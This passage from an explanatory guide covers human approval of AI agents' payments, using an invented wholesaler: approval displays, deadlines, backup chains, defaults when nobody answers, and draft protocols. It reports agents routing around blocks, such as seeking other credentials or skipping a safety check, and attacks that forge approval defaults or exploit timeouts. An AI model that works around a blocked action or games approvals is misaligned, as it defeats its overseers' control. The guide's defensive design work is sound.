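Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing it around the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per group, that difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display.

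The best version followed four principles: repeat the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and link each claim to evidence. Here is how they might apply to the invented wholesaler:

| Part of the request | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What someone approved | 40 boxes of paper at $23.50 each, $940 in total |
| Exact action | Pay $9,400 to the usual supplier's account on file |
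| Consequence | The firm would pay $8,460 for 360 boxes that it didn't order or receive |
| Evidence | Links to the order, delivery record and invoice |

Software should add the trigger and fill in these fields from the company's records, not from the agent's account of what it did, because a misled agent will describe its mistake as correct. If a record is missing, the software should write a note such as "no delivery record found" so the approver can look for it, because a blank field is easy to overlook.

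If better requests raised the invented wholesaler's catch rate from 50% to 75%, approvers would catch 6 wrong payments a week instead of 4, with no more payments held for approval. But going from the short description to the best version added 17 seconds to the median decision, which would come to about 80 minutes a week for 277 requests. The refusal rate for legitimate requests also rose by about 6 percentage points, which would mean 16 more correct payments refused each week.

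Both the benefit and the refusals may be smaller in practice. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, compared with 3% of those in the invented wholesaler's queue, and people who rarely see a bad request are less likely to look for one.

A clear summary can also create misplaced trust. If the software misses the discrepancy in an invoice, a confident statement of the consequence may discourage the approver from opening the invoice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested displays of agents' work and found that people missed errors in long lists of steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster but also gave them false confidence. A company should therefore judge a new request format by the catch rate, not by how quickly approvers answer or how sure they feel.

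## Setting response deadlines and backup approvers

Even a clear request helps only if someone answers it while the action is still worth taking, so a company has to set a deadline for each held action and name backup approvers in case the first approver doesn't reply.

### Working back from the last useful moment

The deadline for a response is the time when the action loses its value, minus the time it takes to carry out and a margin for problems. For example, the invented wholesaler might get a discount on an invoice if its payment arrives by 17:00. The payment takes 30 minutes and the firm keeps a 30-minute margin, so someone has to decide by 16:00. If the agent sends the request at 13:00, it has time to give three approvers an hour each.

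The execution time should be based on a slow payment rather than an average one, and it should include every step after the decision. *Real-Time Decisions*, from the banking software company Increase, applies the same rule to automated decisions. Fetching the details, deciding and sending the answer must all finish before the deadline.

An invoice can have more than one deadline. If the wholesaler misses the 16:00 deadline for a 2% discount on a $5,000 invoice, it loses $100 but still owes the supplier. The agent should then change its approval request from paying $4,900 today to paying $5,000 by the due date.

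The deadline should come from the contract or the order, not from the invoice or an email. Fraudsters often invent urgency, and if the invoice set the deadline, a forged one offering a discount until 17:00 would let them choose how long the approver has to check it. For the same reason, a short deadline never justifies skipping a phone call about new bank details.

When the software divides the time before a deadline among approvers, it should count only the hours when each approver is working or on call. If the agent sends a request at 18:00 on Friday and the deadline is 16:00 on Monday, there are 70 hours left. An equal split among three approvers would give each about 23 hours, and the first two turns would end before anyone came back to work. If the approvers start at 9:00 on Monday, they have only seven working hours to share.

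If a payment is due at 16:00, a request sent at 15:45 leaves too little time to ask three approvers in turn. The software can ask all three at once, but it is better for the agent to request approval as soon as the invoice arrives.

### The chance that nobody answers

Suppose the invented wholesaler's three approvers answer within their hour 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. If their absences are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a request is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 2.4%. That is about 7 of the 277 payments the firm holds each week.

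However, people in the same company are often away at the same time because they go to the same meetings, take the same public holidays and lose access in the same network failures. If everyone is unreachable 5% of the time, and the figures above apply for the other 95%, the chance of no answer is 5% + (95% × 2.4%), or about 7.3%, which means about 20 unanswered requests a week.

| Invented wholesaler's approver chain | Unanswered each week if absences are unrelated | Unanswered each week if everyone is unreachable 5% of the time |
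|---|---|---|
| One approver (80%) | 55 | 66 |
| Two approvers (80%, 70%) | 17 | 30 |
| Three approvers (80%, 70%, 60%) | 7 | 20 |
| Four approvers (80%, 70%, 60%, 60%) | 3 | 16 |

However many approvers the firm adds, about 14 requests a week will still go unanswered because everyone is away at the same time. If the firm has three approvers, adding a fourth would leave about 4 fewer requests unanswered each week, while halving the shared absences to 2.5% would leave about 7 fewer. The firm could do that by choosing a backup in another office or time zone, keeping one approver out of each team meeting, or phoning people when the chat system is down.

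Shared absences can also leave many requests unanswered at once. Being unreachable 5% of the time could mean missing one whole working day in 20, along with all of that day's 55 or so requests. Many of these days, such as public holidays, are known in advance, so the firm can arrange cover.

A company can easily underestimate the problem from its own records. In this example, the approvers' overall response rates would be 76%, 66.5% and 57%, because each person is also away during the shared absences. Multiplying the three miss rates gives a 3.5% chance that nobody answers, less than half the true figure. Counting the requests that nobody answered is safer.

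### More time or more people

A backup helps most when the first approver is away, and extra time helps most when that person is only busy. If the first approver had an independent 80% chance of answering in each of the three hours, waiting for that person alone would leave only 0.8% of requests unanswered, fewer than the three-person chain. In practice, someone who misses the first hour may be on a plane or on leave and miss the next two as well. The company can check its response log to see whether late approvers are more often busy or away. If most late answers come within another hour, it should give each approver more time. If they rarely come the same day, it should go to the backup sooner.

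Asking everyone at once gives each person the full three hours, but it takes up far more attention. Each of the invented wholesaler's approvers would receive all 277 requests a week. When the software asks them in turn, the second receives about 55 and the third about 17, if absences are unrelated. People who know others have the same request may also leave it to them. It is therefore better to ask in turn for routine payments and to ask everyone at once when time is short.

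As a middle course, the agent platform in T-Systems' *Approvals & HITL* alerts backup approvers when a deadline is approaching, so they can start reading the request before the first approver's time runs out.

A refusal is an answer, so it should end the chain. If the software passed refused payments to the next person, a wrong payment would have three chances of approval. At the invented wholesaler, where each careful approver catches half of the wrong payments, a wrong payment's chance of getting through would rise from 50% to 87.5% if the three approvers judged independently.

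Backups also need the authority to decide. If requests go to a role instead of a named person, as in AdCP, it is easy to arrange cover for a manager but harder for a chief financial officer. A company has only one chief financial officer, so it should appoint a deputy in writing ahead of time. AdCP's governance agent works out the role from the context, but for payments a fixed rule is safer because a wrong guess could send a request for a large payment to a junior approver.

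### The Human Escalation Mechanism's timetable

Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism sets detailed timing rules for a chain of approvers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lasts at most six months unless its author renews it. The IETF's status page lists the June 2026 version as an individual draft, so it is not a standard.

The June version was due to expire on December 10, 2026, but Sato renewed the draft before then. Version 07, dated September 5, 2026, lasts until March 5, 2027, and has the same timing rules. The text is still rough. Version 05 had only a placeholder for the timing rules, and Sato restored them in version 06.

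The main rules are:

- Each approver has a time limit of at least 60 seconds, which starts when the software delivers the request or tries to.
- If delivery fails, the software asks the next person immediately.
- If an approver's time runs out and the request moves down the chain, the next person must receive it within 30 seconds.
- Each approver can defer a request once, with a reason, for no longer than the original time limit. The software should remind them when 20% of the extended time is left.

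The 60-second minimum prevents very short limits but is too short for most purchase approvals. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took a median of 33 seconds to decide on a full request that was already in front of them. An approver who has to find their phone, open the invoice and call a supplier needs far longer.

The delivery rule helps when a message bounces, but not when it reaches a phone on silent. The 30-second rule is easy to meet and adds at most a minute to a chain of three approvers.

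Deferral is useful because it shows that the approver has seen the request, but the limit on deferring applies to each person separately. If all three of the invented wholesaler's approvers deferred for an hour, the three-hour chain would take six hours and the firm would miss the discount. So it also needs a final cut-off of 16:00 that no deferral can extend.

Under another rule, the agent cannot see the list of approvers. The stated reason in the June version is to protect people's contact details. Hiding the list also makes it harder for an attacker who controls the agent to time a false request for when the least careful approver is on duty.

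The draft also has a rule against approval fatigue that can conflict with deadlines. In its example, an approver's time per decision drops from 45 seconds to under 3 seconds, and the software makes that person rest for 30 minutes. The invented wholesaler gives each approver an hour to respond, and the rest would take up half of it, so its software should pass waiting requests to a backup during the rest.

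### Waiting times in existing tools

Existing tools give approvers anything from two seconds to several days to respond, largely because they reach them in different ways. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* covers card payments, where a merchant is waiting for the answer. *What happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) presents sample code for Microsoft's agent toolkit that has a person type "yes" or "no". Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* explains how an application can ask for approval on a user's own device.

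Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* include sample programs that developers can adapt for longer waits. ESCALATE.md (2026) is a self-described open standard for writing down an agent's approval rules.

| Tool | Time allowed | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 2 seconds | The company's software |
| *What happens when nobody approves the agent* | 5 seconds, up to 5 times | A person already at the screen |
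| Auth0 | 1 second to 5 minutes; 5 minutes by default | A person on their own device |
| Temporal's sample | 5 minutes by default | A person, through a separate program |
| ESCALATE.md | 10 minutes for chat, 15 for email, 30 overall | A person or team |
| Cloudflare's expense example | 7 days, with a reminder after 4 hours and a manager alerted after 24 | A person, then their manager |

Stripe allows two seconds to answer a card authorization request, which is too short for a person to review the purchase. A company that wants a person to approve an agent's card purchases therefore has to get the approval before the agent uses the card. The software that answers Stripe can then check that the approval exists and that the amount and merchant match it.

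Auth0 limits approval requests to five minutes, so a company would have to send a request 12 times to keep it open for an hour. The company can instead keep the request in its own queue and use Auth0 for final confirmation once the approver has read everything. The message that identifies the request can have only 64 characters, so the order and payment details have to appear elsewhere.

The choice of channel also affects security. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* recommends notifications in a phone app because email is more vulnerable to phishing. An approver who is used to clicking "approve" in emails could click a link in a forged one. An email about a held payment should therefore only tell the approver to log in to the queue.

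The reasons given for these limits mostly support having a limit, not choosing a particular length. Cloudflare sets a timeout so that work doesn't wait forever, which would justify two days as well as seven. *What happens when nobody approves the agent* uses short, repeated attempts to show how a program can handle silence and invalid answers, and a total of 25 seconds is convenient for a demonstration. ESCALATE.md gives people longer to answer an email than a chat message, which is sensible if they check email less often. A company can borrow the structure of these examples, such as Cloudflare's reminder before it alerts a manager, but it should base the times on its own deadlines and response log.

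### Saving the agent's work during a long wait

An ordinary program keeps its place in the computer's memory and loses it when the computer restarts. If a request can wait for days, the software has to save the agent's place somewhere more permanent. Restate's *Approvals with Pause & Resume* describes how its system does this:

1. The agent creates a saved placeholder for the answer, with a unique ID.
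2. It sends the ID to the approver with the request.
3. The agent shuts down, so the company doesn't pay for computing while it waits.
4. When the approver answers, the reply goes to the placeholder with that ID.
5. The agent starts again from the point where it paused, even if the computer has restarted in the meantime.

The software has to save the deadline too, or the approver could get another seven days after each restart. Temporal's timers continue through restarts. Its sample program also accepts an answer only if the ID matches the pending request, so a late reply about one invoice can't approve another.

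Restate's sample code sets its approval threshold, insurance claims above 1,000, only in the language model's instructions, which is a separate weakness that a company shouldn't copy.

For agents that write and run code, Cloudflare uses a different method. After the approval, the software runs the same code again from the beginning, but it takes the results of steps finished before the pause from a log instead of repeating them. This prevents the agent from placing the same order twice. However, if the agent looked up a price on Monday and the code runs again on Thursday, it will still use Monday's price. Any check of current facts therefore has to be a new step after the approval.

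A log can't prevent every duplicate payment. If the computer fails just after the bank accepts a payment, the log may not include it, and the agent may try again. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique reference so that the payment service can detect and ignore a second attempt.

The saved record should contain the exact action. Sill's *Human in the loop* describes a payment tool that stores the checked order and puts it in a review queue. No money moves until a reviewer decides, and an approved order then goes through the same payment process as any other.

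During the wait, Sato's draft blocks every change to the item under review but lets the agent read records, plan, and work on other items. One disputed invoice at the invented wholesaler therefore doesn't have to stop the rest of the week's payments. But the agent's running total should include requested payments, so a large payment that waits for a week would also use up part of the agent's allowance for that week.

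### Why approvals expire

An approver decides based on the facts at the time, which may have changed if the agent acts weeks later. AdCP therefore gives each approval an expiry time, in a field called expires_at. The agent must act before then or ask again. If an approval has conditions, the agent must make the required changes and submit the purchase for another check.

An approval's expiry time is separate from the approver's deadline. The invented wholesaler's approvers have until 16:00 to answer, but the payment can start as late as 16:30 and still arrive by 17:00. An approval of the discounted payment should therefore expire at 16:30, even if someone gave it at 13:10. The 30-minute margin leaves time to start the payment after a last-minute approval.

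It also matters whether the agent has to start or finish the action before the expiry time. In Sato's draft, the time limit on a conditional approval applies to the start, so an action that begins in time may finish late. If the invented wholesaler used that rule with an expiry time of 17:00, a payment could start at 16:59 and arrive at 17:29, too late for the discount.

An approval can also go out of date within minutes, so the software should check the main facts again just before it pays. AdCP checks once when the agent proposes an action and again just before the purchase. Fabric's *Governance and delegated control* describes a strict version of this for the first launch of a marketing campaign. A person's approval covers one message from one exact version of the campaign and expires after four hours. The software checks the approval again during the process and at the final step.

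For a purchasing agent, the second check could cover the following facts.

| Check again | What may have changed | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The discount or the supplier's quote has ended | Hold the payment again with the new amount |
| Balance | Other payments have used the money | Wait for funds, and ask again if the approval expires first |
| Payee | Someone has changed the supplier's bank details | Hold the payment until an approver confirms the new account by phone |
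| Invoice | An employee has already paid it | Cancel the payment |
| Company rules | The supplier is now a possible sanctions match, or the hard ceiling is lower | Apply the current rules |

The last row means a person's approval doesn't override the rules. The same is true in Sato's draft, where the software checks the policy after the approval and blocks the action if the policy forbids it.

If every small change sent a payment back for approval, approvers would see many requests twice. They can avoid some of these repeats by approving a range. For example, a manager at the hypothetical wholesaler could approve $4,900 before the discount ends and up to $5,000 afterwards, for the same invoice and account.

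Each approval should also work only once. Auth0 asks the user to decide on every request instead of relying on earlier permissions. Sato's draft rejects a second answer to an already resolved request, even if the answer has a valid digital signature, because a signature proves who approved the request but not that the approval is unused. In that draft, the approver's signature covers the request's ID but not the amount or the payee, so to confirm what the person approved, the software also has to verify the signed request with that ID and compare it with the payment it is about to make.

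## What the agent does when no one answers

Even with three approvers, the invented wholesaler can expect between 7 and 20 of its 277 weekly requests to go unanswered. When a request's deadline passes without an answer, the software applies the default on silence. The choice of default matters most on days when nobody is reachable and all of the day's requests, about 55, expire.

### Six possible defaults

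| Default on silence | What happens | Example from the invented wholesaler | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The software closes the request | An order at a price that has now expired | Someone must start again if the action was right |
| Keep holding | The request stays open | An invoice due next week | People may forget about it |
| Pass to another person | The next approver receives the request | Any request with time left | The chain eventually runs out |
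| End the task | The agent stops all its work on the task | An agent that keeps making strange requests | Useful work stops too |
| Take a smaller, reversible step | The agent does a part that it can undo | Reserving stock for 48 hours instead of buying it | Many actions have no such step |
| Go ahead | The agent acts as if someone had approved | A routine payment to a known payee | Nobody has checked the action |

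Passing the request to another approver only postpones the choice, because the last approver may not answer either. The software therefore needs another default for when that happens.

Refusing a payment request and holding it both keep the money in the account, but refusing also releases the amount the software had set aside and lets the requester know to make other plans. If the software holds the request, a manager who comes back on Monday can still approve it. For most invoices, it makes sense to hold the request until the payment is no longer worth making, then refuse it.

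A smaller step should be one the agent may take without approval anyway, and it has to be easy to undo. Reserving goods qualifies if the supplier doesn't charge for it, but paying half of a doubtful invoice doesn't qualify, because the firm could lose that half.

Sources disagree about whether an agent should wait indefinitely for an answer. AWS lists doing so as a mistake, because the agent's work stalls whenever reviewers are away. A harness is the program that turns a language model's replies into actions, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports that four of the five harnesses tested wait indefinitely. Joshi objects to timeouts because the software then answers on the person's behalf. One alternative is to send a single reminder and keep waiting.

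Much of the disagreement comes from how soon a person will see the request. Someone working alongside a programming agent will probably see it soon, so waiting does little harm. Joshi thinks an agent that runs on a schedule with nobody watching should immediately refuse anything that needs approval, because the request would otherwise wait forever. A purchasing agent with an approval queue is in between. Nobody is watching on Friday night, but someone will open the queue on Monday, so refusing immediately would discard requests that a person could still approve.

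### Consent and veto

If the agent goes ahead when no one answers, it no longer needs the approver's consent, and the approver can only veto the action. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished these two arrangements in a ten-level scale of automation published in 1978, which Cummings and Mitchell reproduce in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7, the computer acts first and then informs the person, as in the "run and notify" class.

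If an approver reads every request in time, consent and veto give the same result. A veto saves the invented wholesaler's approvers from clicking "approve" on 269 correct payments a week, but they still have to read every request to find the 8 wrong ones. If they stop reading, the log looks the same as if they had read everything and objected to nothing.

Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment that comes close to comparing consent with veto. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones that had to attack targets on a schedule, with three people at each of four levels of automation. In the veto group, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to stop it. In the group most like consent, the computer warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but the operator armed and fired the weapons.

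In sessions with 7 unexpected events, all four groups performed about equally well. In sessions with 13, the consent-like group scored worst, while the veto group did about as well as the two groups with less help. Operators hit eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. The veto group and the fully manual group hit more wrong targets than the other two, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

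Cummings and Mitchell see signs of automation bias in the veto group, which understood the current situation best but still let the computer fire at wrong targets. But the manual group, which had no automated firing to rely on, also made more of these errors. Eight errors among 12 people are too few to show whether automation bias affected the veto group. The consent-like group's low score came mainly from operators who kept asking to postpone their deadlines, so it is weak evidence about consent itself.

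Two earlier drone studies by Ruff and colleagues, which Cummings and Mitchell summarize, were also inconclusive. In the 2002 study, operators did best when the computer needed their consent. The 2004 study found no difference between requiring consent and allowing a veto.

You and Zhou (2026) studied a related choice in *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*. They had 53 people try a home system that records when someone takes medicine. One version asked for confirmation, another recorded the event and offered an undo button, and a third did everything automatically. Participants rated the fully automatic version lower for trust, autonomy and satisfaction, and they preferred less work as long as they could still correct mistakes. These are opinions about a medicine log, though, and an undo button that can correct a log entry would not bring back a payment.

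The experiments therefore don't show that people catch more errors under one system than the other. The argument for consent is that a wrong payment isn't sent if nobody reviews it, whereas under a veto it goes out.

### Rules in two draft protocols

Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism, an Internet-Draft, requires a company to choose the default in advance and forbids the software from determining it when time runs out. This prevents an agent or a hurried manager from choosing whichever outcome is convenient then.

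When one approver doesn't answer, Sato allows four outcomes: ask the next person, suspend the item, end the agent's session, or approve automatically. Automatic approval has several restrictions:

- The software must first check the action against the company's policy. If the policy forbids the action, the software suspends the item instead.
- It isn't available for kinds of action that the company has marked as high-value. The software must reject any configuration that tries to allow it.
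- It isn't available when a policy rule sent the action to a person in the first place.

If every approver in the chain has timed out, the agent's only remaining options are to suspend the item or end the session. It suspends the item unless the company has chosen otherwise, and a person then has to resolve it. Ending the session also cancels the agent's credentials, which would be excessive for one unanswered invoice.

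These rules would forbid automatic approval for nearly all of the invented wholesaler's held payments, because its value limits and other triggers are policy rules. The ban on high-value actions is less reliable, since the company decides which actions count as high-value, and a company that marks none gets no protection from the ban.

A second Internet-Draft, *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026), puts the deadline and the default into each request and has the agent sign them. In one example, an agent asks to release a payment to a vendor. The controller doesn't answer within 600 seconds, so the request counts as rejected and the payment isn't released. The software then issues a signed receipt that lists the timeout, not a person, as the source of the decision, so an auditor can tell an unanswered request from one that someone refused.

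The agent writes the request, so an attacker who controls the agent could set the default to "approve" and the deadline to one second. Kumaresan leaves policy decisions to other software, so a company that uses this design should have its own system fill in both fields, or reject any request whose values differ from its policy.

### Defaults in existing products

| Tool or guidance | What happens on silence | Can the action go ahead? |
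|---|---|---|
| AWS | Alert backup reviewers or management, or use a safe fallback | The fallback typically blocks it |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Refuse after 300 seconds, in its example | Yes, if the company changes the setting |
| HiveMQ | Go ahead after 5 minutes, unless the company changes the setting | Yes |
| Claude Code with no user present | End the program after repeated blocked actions | No |

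In Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for its toolkit, the default is to deny unanswered requests, because silence should not count as approval. Developers can allow the action instead, but Microsoft expects this to be rare because an unimportant action wouldn't need approval. The sample program for Microsoft's agent toolkit that asks five times and waits five seconds each time also refuses if nobody answers. It then refuses every further request until the user gives the agent a new instruction, so the agent can't keep asking.

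HiveMQ, whose platform connects industrial equipment, takes the opposite approach. When time runs out, an agent can continue, skip the action for now, or reject it, according to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*. The default is to continue. The company recommends "reject" for what it calls controlled actions, such as deleting records or stopping a production line. A business therefore has to check this setting for each action. If it asks for approval but leaves the default unchanged, it may unknowingly give people five minutes to stop the action before the agent proceeds.

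For nights and weekends, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call, running the agent only during staffed hours, or letting the action proceed after a short timeout. It limits the last option to actions that are acceptable to run without approval. Even then, a mistake made at night can go unnoticed until morning, so the other two options are safer for payments.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker that blocks dangerous actions and tells the agent to look for a safer way to do the job. After 3 blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no screen on which to ask, the software ends the program. This is a sensible default for a programming task that someone can restart, but a purchasing agent that stopped completely would leave the rest of the day's invoices unpaid.

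Any of these defaults can fail if the software ignores the decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 59 public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, and compared what happened after "approve" and "reject". In four, the action ran after a rejection. Three of those never checked the person's answer, and the fourth recorded "Approved" on its rejection path. The researchers chose workflows that were easy to interpret, so 4 in 59 isn't an estimate of how common the fault is. But a workflow that ignores a rejection may ignore a timeout too, so a company should test both on a payment that can't really go out.

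### The case for going ahead

Waiting costs money too. Suppose the invented wholesaler has received no answer about a $20,000 payment. Eight of its 277 held payments are wrong, so the chance of an error is about 2.9%, and the firm loses 60% of the value of a wrong payment. Paying without an answer therefore costs about $347 on average. If a day's delay costs $200, it is cheaper to hold the payment. The two costs are equal when

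p × 0.6 × $20,000 = $200

where p is the chance of an error. This gives p = 1.67%, and below that figure, going ahead is cheaper.

This comparison favors holding because it assumes that the person who answers the next day will catch every error. The firm's approvers catch only half. At that rate, waiting a day saves about $173, less than the $200 it costs, and the break-even point rises to 3.33%. Longer waits are even harder to justify, since a two-day delay costs $400, more than the entire average loss of $347.

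The average held payment is therefore a close call, but the reason for the hold can settle the matter. Here are the figures for different $20,000 payments:

| Invented wholesaler's $20,000 payment | Chance of error | Average loss if paid without review | Average saving if someone reviews it a day later | Cheaper on average, at $200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known payee | 0.32% | $38 | $19 | Go ahead |
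| Average held payment | 2.9% | $347 | $173 | Go ahead, by a small margin |
| New payee | 4% | $480 | $240 | Hold |
| Flagged by the deviation rule | 10.5% | $1,260 | $630 | Hold |

The first row is the best argument for going ahead without an answer. Reviewing a $20,000 payment to a known payee costs $10 and saves $19, so it is worth asking. Waiting a day costs $200, so it isn't worth waiting that long. Microsoft argues that an unimportant action wouldn't need approval, which leaves out payments like this one that are worth a quick check but not a long delay.

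However, the firm gains an average of only $9 from each of these reviews. If it is willing to send such payments when nobody answers, it could stop holding them and give its approvers more time for the riskier ones. Going ahead without an answer is useful only for payments that are too risky to send without asking but not risky enough to hold until someone answers.

The averages also assume that unanswered requests are no riskier than the rest, which is unlikely. Approvers may answer the easy requests first and leave the doubtful ones until time runs out. Requests are most likely to go unanswered when people are overloaded. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, overloaded operators either ignored some of their drones or tried to watch all of them and missed most of their deadlines. If all the invented wholesaler's approvers were away for a day, going ahead would release about 55 payments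 without review, including one or two wrong ones.

An attacker can also arrange for no one to answer, for example by flooding the queue or sending a false invoice just before a public holiday. Kumaresan points out that a dishonest service between the agent and the approver could delay or withhold requests. If the agent refuses by default, this only stops payments, but if it goes ahead by default, blocking the request is enough to get the payment approved.

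An average can also hide a large loss. The $347 average loss combines a 97% chance of losing nothing with a 2.9% chance of losing about $12,000. A small firm might reasonably prefer the more predictable $200 cost of delay, even when going ahead is slightly cheaper on average.

For payments, the agent should therefore hold by default. A company that wants exceptions could limit them to known payees with no warnings and cap the total the agent can release without an answer in a day. Without the cap, the agent would approve the most payments on the days when the fewest people were checking. Paying someone to answer may be cheaper still. If the invented wholesaler could pay a manager $50 to answer on a Friday evening, it would get the review and avoid most of the delay.

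### When doing nothing causes the harm

Treating silence as a refusal is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose the wholesaler has scheduled a $20,000 payment for 20:00 on Friday. At 19:00, the agent discovers that someone changed the supplier's bank details that afternoon, and it asks for permission to stop the payment. If nobody answers under that rule, the money goes to an account that may belong to a fraudster.

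HiveMQ's sample configuration has the same difficulty. When a product fails its quality checks, the agent asks for approval to stop the production line. If nobody replies within 10 minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. An unnecessary stop is expensive, which is a reason to require approval. But if the fault could injure someone, waiting 10 minutes and then leaving the line running is the wrong outcome.

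The solution is to authorize a protective step in advance. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safety design for robots controlled by language models, blocks ordinary actions whenever its checks fail or can't run. It allows a small set of emergency actions under a separate policy, such as stopping movement, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for human help. Each of these actions has its own narrow conditions.

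For the invented wholesaler, the equivalent might be a rule that lets the agent pause any scheduled payment if the payee's bank details have changed since someone approved it. The agent would pause the payment at once and then ask a person what to do. It could not cancel the payment, change the amount or send the money elsewhere. A manager has already approved the pause and its conditions, so the agent isn't treating silence as approval.

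The pause should last until a time when someone can reasonably be expected to decide, such as noon on the next working day. A 24-hour pause that began on Friday evening would end on Saturday, and the payment might then go out before anyone has seen the warning. If that deadline also passes without an answer, the payment should stay on hold.

Even a protective step can cause harm. Pausing a correct payment costs the firm $200 a day, and someone who can trigger pauses could stop it from paying its suppliers. Sato warns of a similar attack, in which repeated requests for human judgment freeze an item, and requires a limit on the number of such requests per agent session. An unusually large number of pauses in a day should alert a manager through a separate channel, since the cause could be an attack or a faulty rule. Blocking further pauses would be risky, because an attacker could trigger enough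 pauses to reach the limit and then send a fraudulent payment.

### What the agent does while it waits

While one request waits for approval, the agent can do other work. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software gives the agent a reference number and an estimated waiting time for the held action, so the agent can also tell the user about the delay or plan alternatives.

While it waits, the agent should continue only with work that doesn't depend on the missing answer. If the invented wholesaler's agent is waiting for approval to buy shelving, it can still match invoices, but it shouldn't book the installers. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating groups of agents, holds dependent work and lets unrelated work continue. When the waiting time runs out, the missing answer doesn't count as acceptance, and the question goes to a supervisor, who can ask for clarification, give the work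 to someone else or change the plan so that the answer is no longer needed.

*AutoSwarm* also checks for circular waiting before it starts a required wait. In purchasing, for example, an approver might want to see a delivery note before releasing a payment, while the supplier won't ship until it has been paid. Neither more time nor another reminder would help, so the agent should report the conflict to someone who can change the terms.

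The agent should also tell the person who requested the purchase that it is on hold, why, and when the approval request will expire. That person may know the approver is on leave, or may no longer need the goods. The agent should report a payment as complete only after the bank confirms it, since an approved action doesn't always run. In one of Deng and colleagues' tests, CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, recorded people's approvals after a pause but failed to carry out 336 of the 672 approved actions.

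Repeated requests can lead to duplicate payments. If the agent submits the same invoice again after an hour of silence, two approvers might each approve one copy. The software should recognize the invoice and add a reminder to the existing request instead of creating a new one. A payment may also have gone through even though the software reported a timeout. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found agent frameworks in which an action finished after a reported timeout, and others in which an action ran twice when the agent resumed. The agent should check the payment's status with the bank before it tries again.

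The agent must not look for another way to get the same result. If a $20,000 payment is on hold, the agent might split it into smaller payments, use a company card, ask a different agent to pay or send the request to a more lenient manager. It could do this without bad intent, since language models often try something else when they meet an obstacle. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent that couldn't log in began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In another, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, so it retried with an option that skipped the check.

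The wording of the software's reply may help discourage the agent from trying again. According to Joshi, a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. A better message explains whether a person, a rule or the absence of an approver stopped the action, and confirms that the action didn't take place, for example "Nobody has answered. The payment has not been made. Do not pay this invoice another way." Joshi notes that such wording discourages workarounds but can't prevent them, so the software also needs to lock the invoice against payment by any other route.

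While it waits, the agent can still plan an alternative, such as by getting a quote from a second supplier, but it should submit the new purchase for approval and link it to the original request. Without that link, one manager could approve the alternative while a colleague approves the original, and the firm would buy the same goods twice.

### Late answers

An approver may respond on Monday to a request that expired on Friday. If the software has already refused the request, a late "yes" should start a new one. The software can fill in the old details, update the price and the balance, and ask the approver to confirm. The approver can see any differences, and confirming takes a few seconds if there are none.

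In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, the software checks an approved action again before it runs, even if the approval came promptly. This second check is more necessary when the approval comes late.

Deng and colleagues show what can happen without it, using three models and simulated bank accounts in Agno, another toolkit for building agents. In one test, a person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, so the transfer no longer met the condition, but the transfer still went out in all four trials with each model. In a second test, the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. The old transfer went out every time, before the software had processed the new instruction.

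If the default was to keep holding, the request is still open and an answer on Monday isn't late, but the software has to repeat its checks before it pays. If the request has moved to a second approver, the first approver's "yes" can count as long as that person still has authority and nobody else has decided.

A late "no" should stop the payment at once if the money hasn't gone out, even if a second approver has said yes, because a wrong stop usually causes only a delay. The two approvers can then settle their disagreement. If the money has already gone out, the software should alert someone who can call the bank and try to recover it. Sato's draft accepts decisions only on requests that are still active, so a company that follows it needs a separate way to cancel an approved payment.

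The log should record silence, refusal and technical failure separately. Joshi describes a program that answered "cancel" to its own open request as it shut down, and the agent treated this as a person's refusal. The agent might then drop a purchase that nobody had rejected. The mistake would also distort the company's records. A manager who saw many refusals might tighten the thresholds when the problem was that nobody had answered.

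## Testing thresholds in shadow mode

A company can check many of the estimates behind its thresholds before it uses them to hold payments. In shadow mode, software applies the thresholds to real actions and records what they would do, without affecting the actions. The invented wholesaler expects its rules to hold 277 of its 2,000 weekly payments, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. A few weeks in shadow mode would show whether the 277 estimate is right. Checking the estimate of 8 wrong payments would take much longer, because wrong payments are rare and the firm doesn't find all of them.

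Existing safeguards, including any older limits on the agent, have to stay on during the test, since a threshold in shadow mode stops nothing. If people approve every payment today, they should keep doing so while the software records which payments the new thresholds would have released. A company should hold changes to bank details and possible sanctions matches from the first day, without a trial, because it would keep those rules whatever a test showed.

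### From replay to enforcement

The safest way to introduce thresholds has four steps:

1. Replay: the software applies the proposed thresholds to past payments.
2. Silent running: it applies them to live payments and only logs the results.
3. Warnings: people see which payments the thresholds would hold, but the thresholds still don't block anything.
4. Enforcement: the thresholds hold payments.

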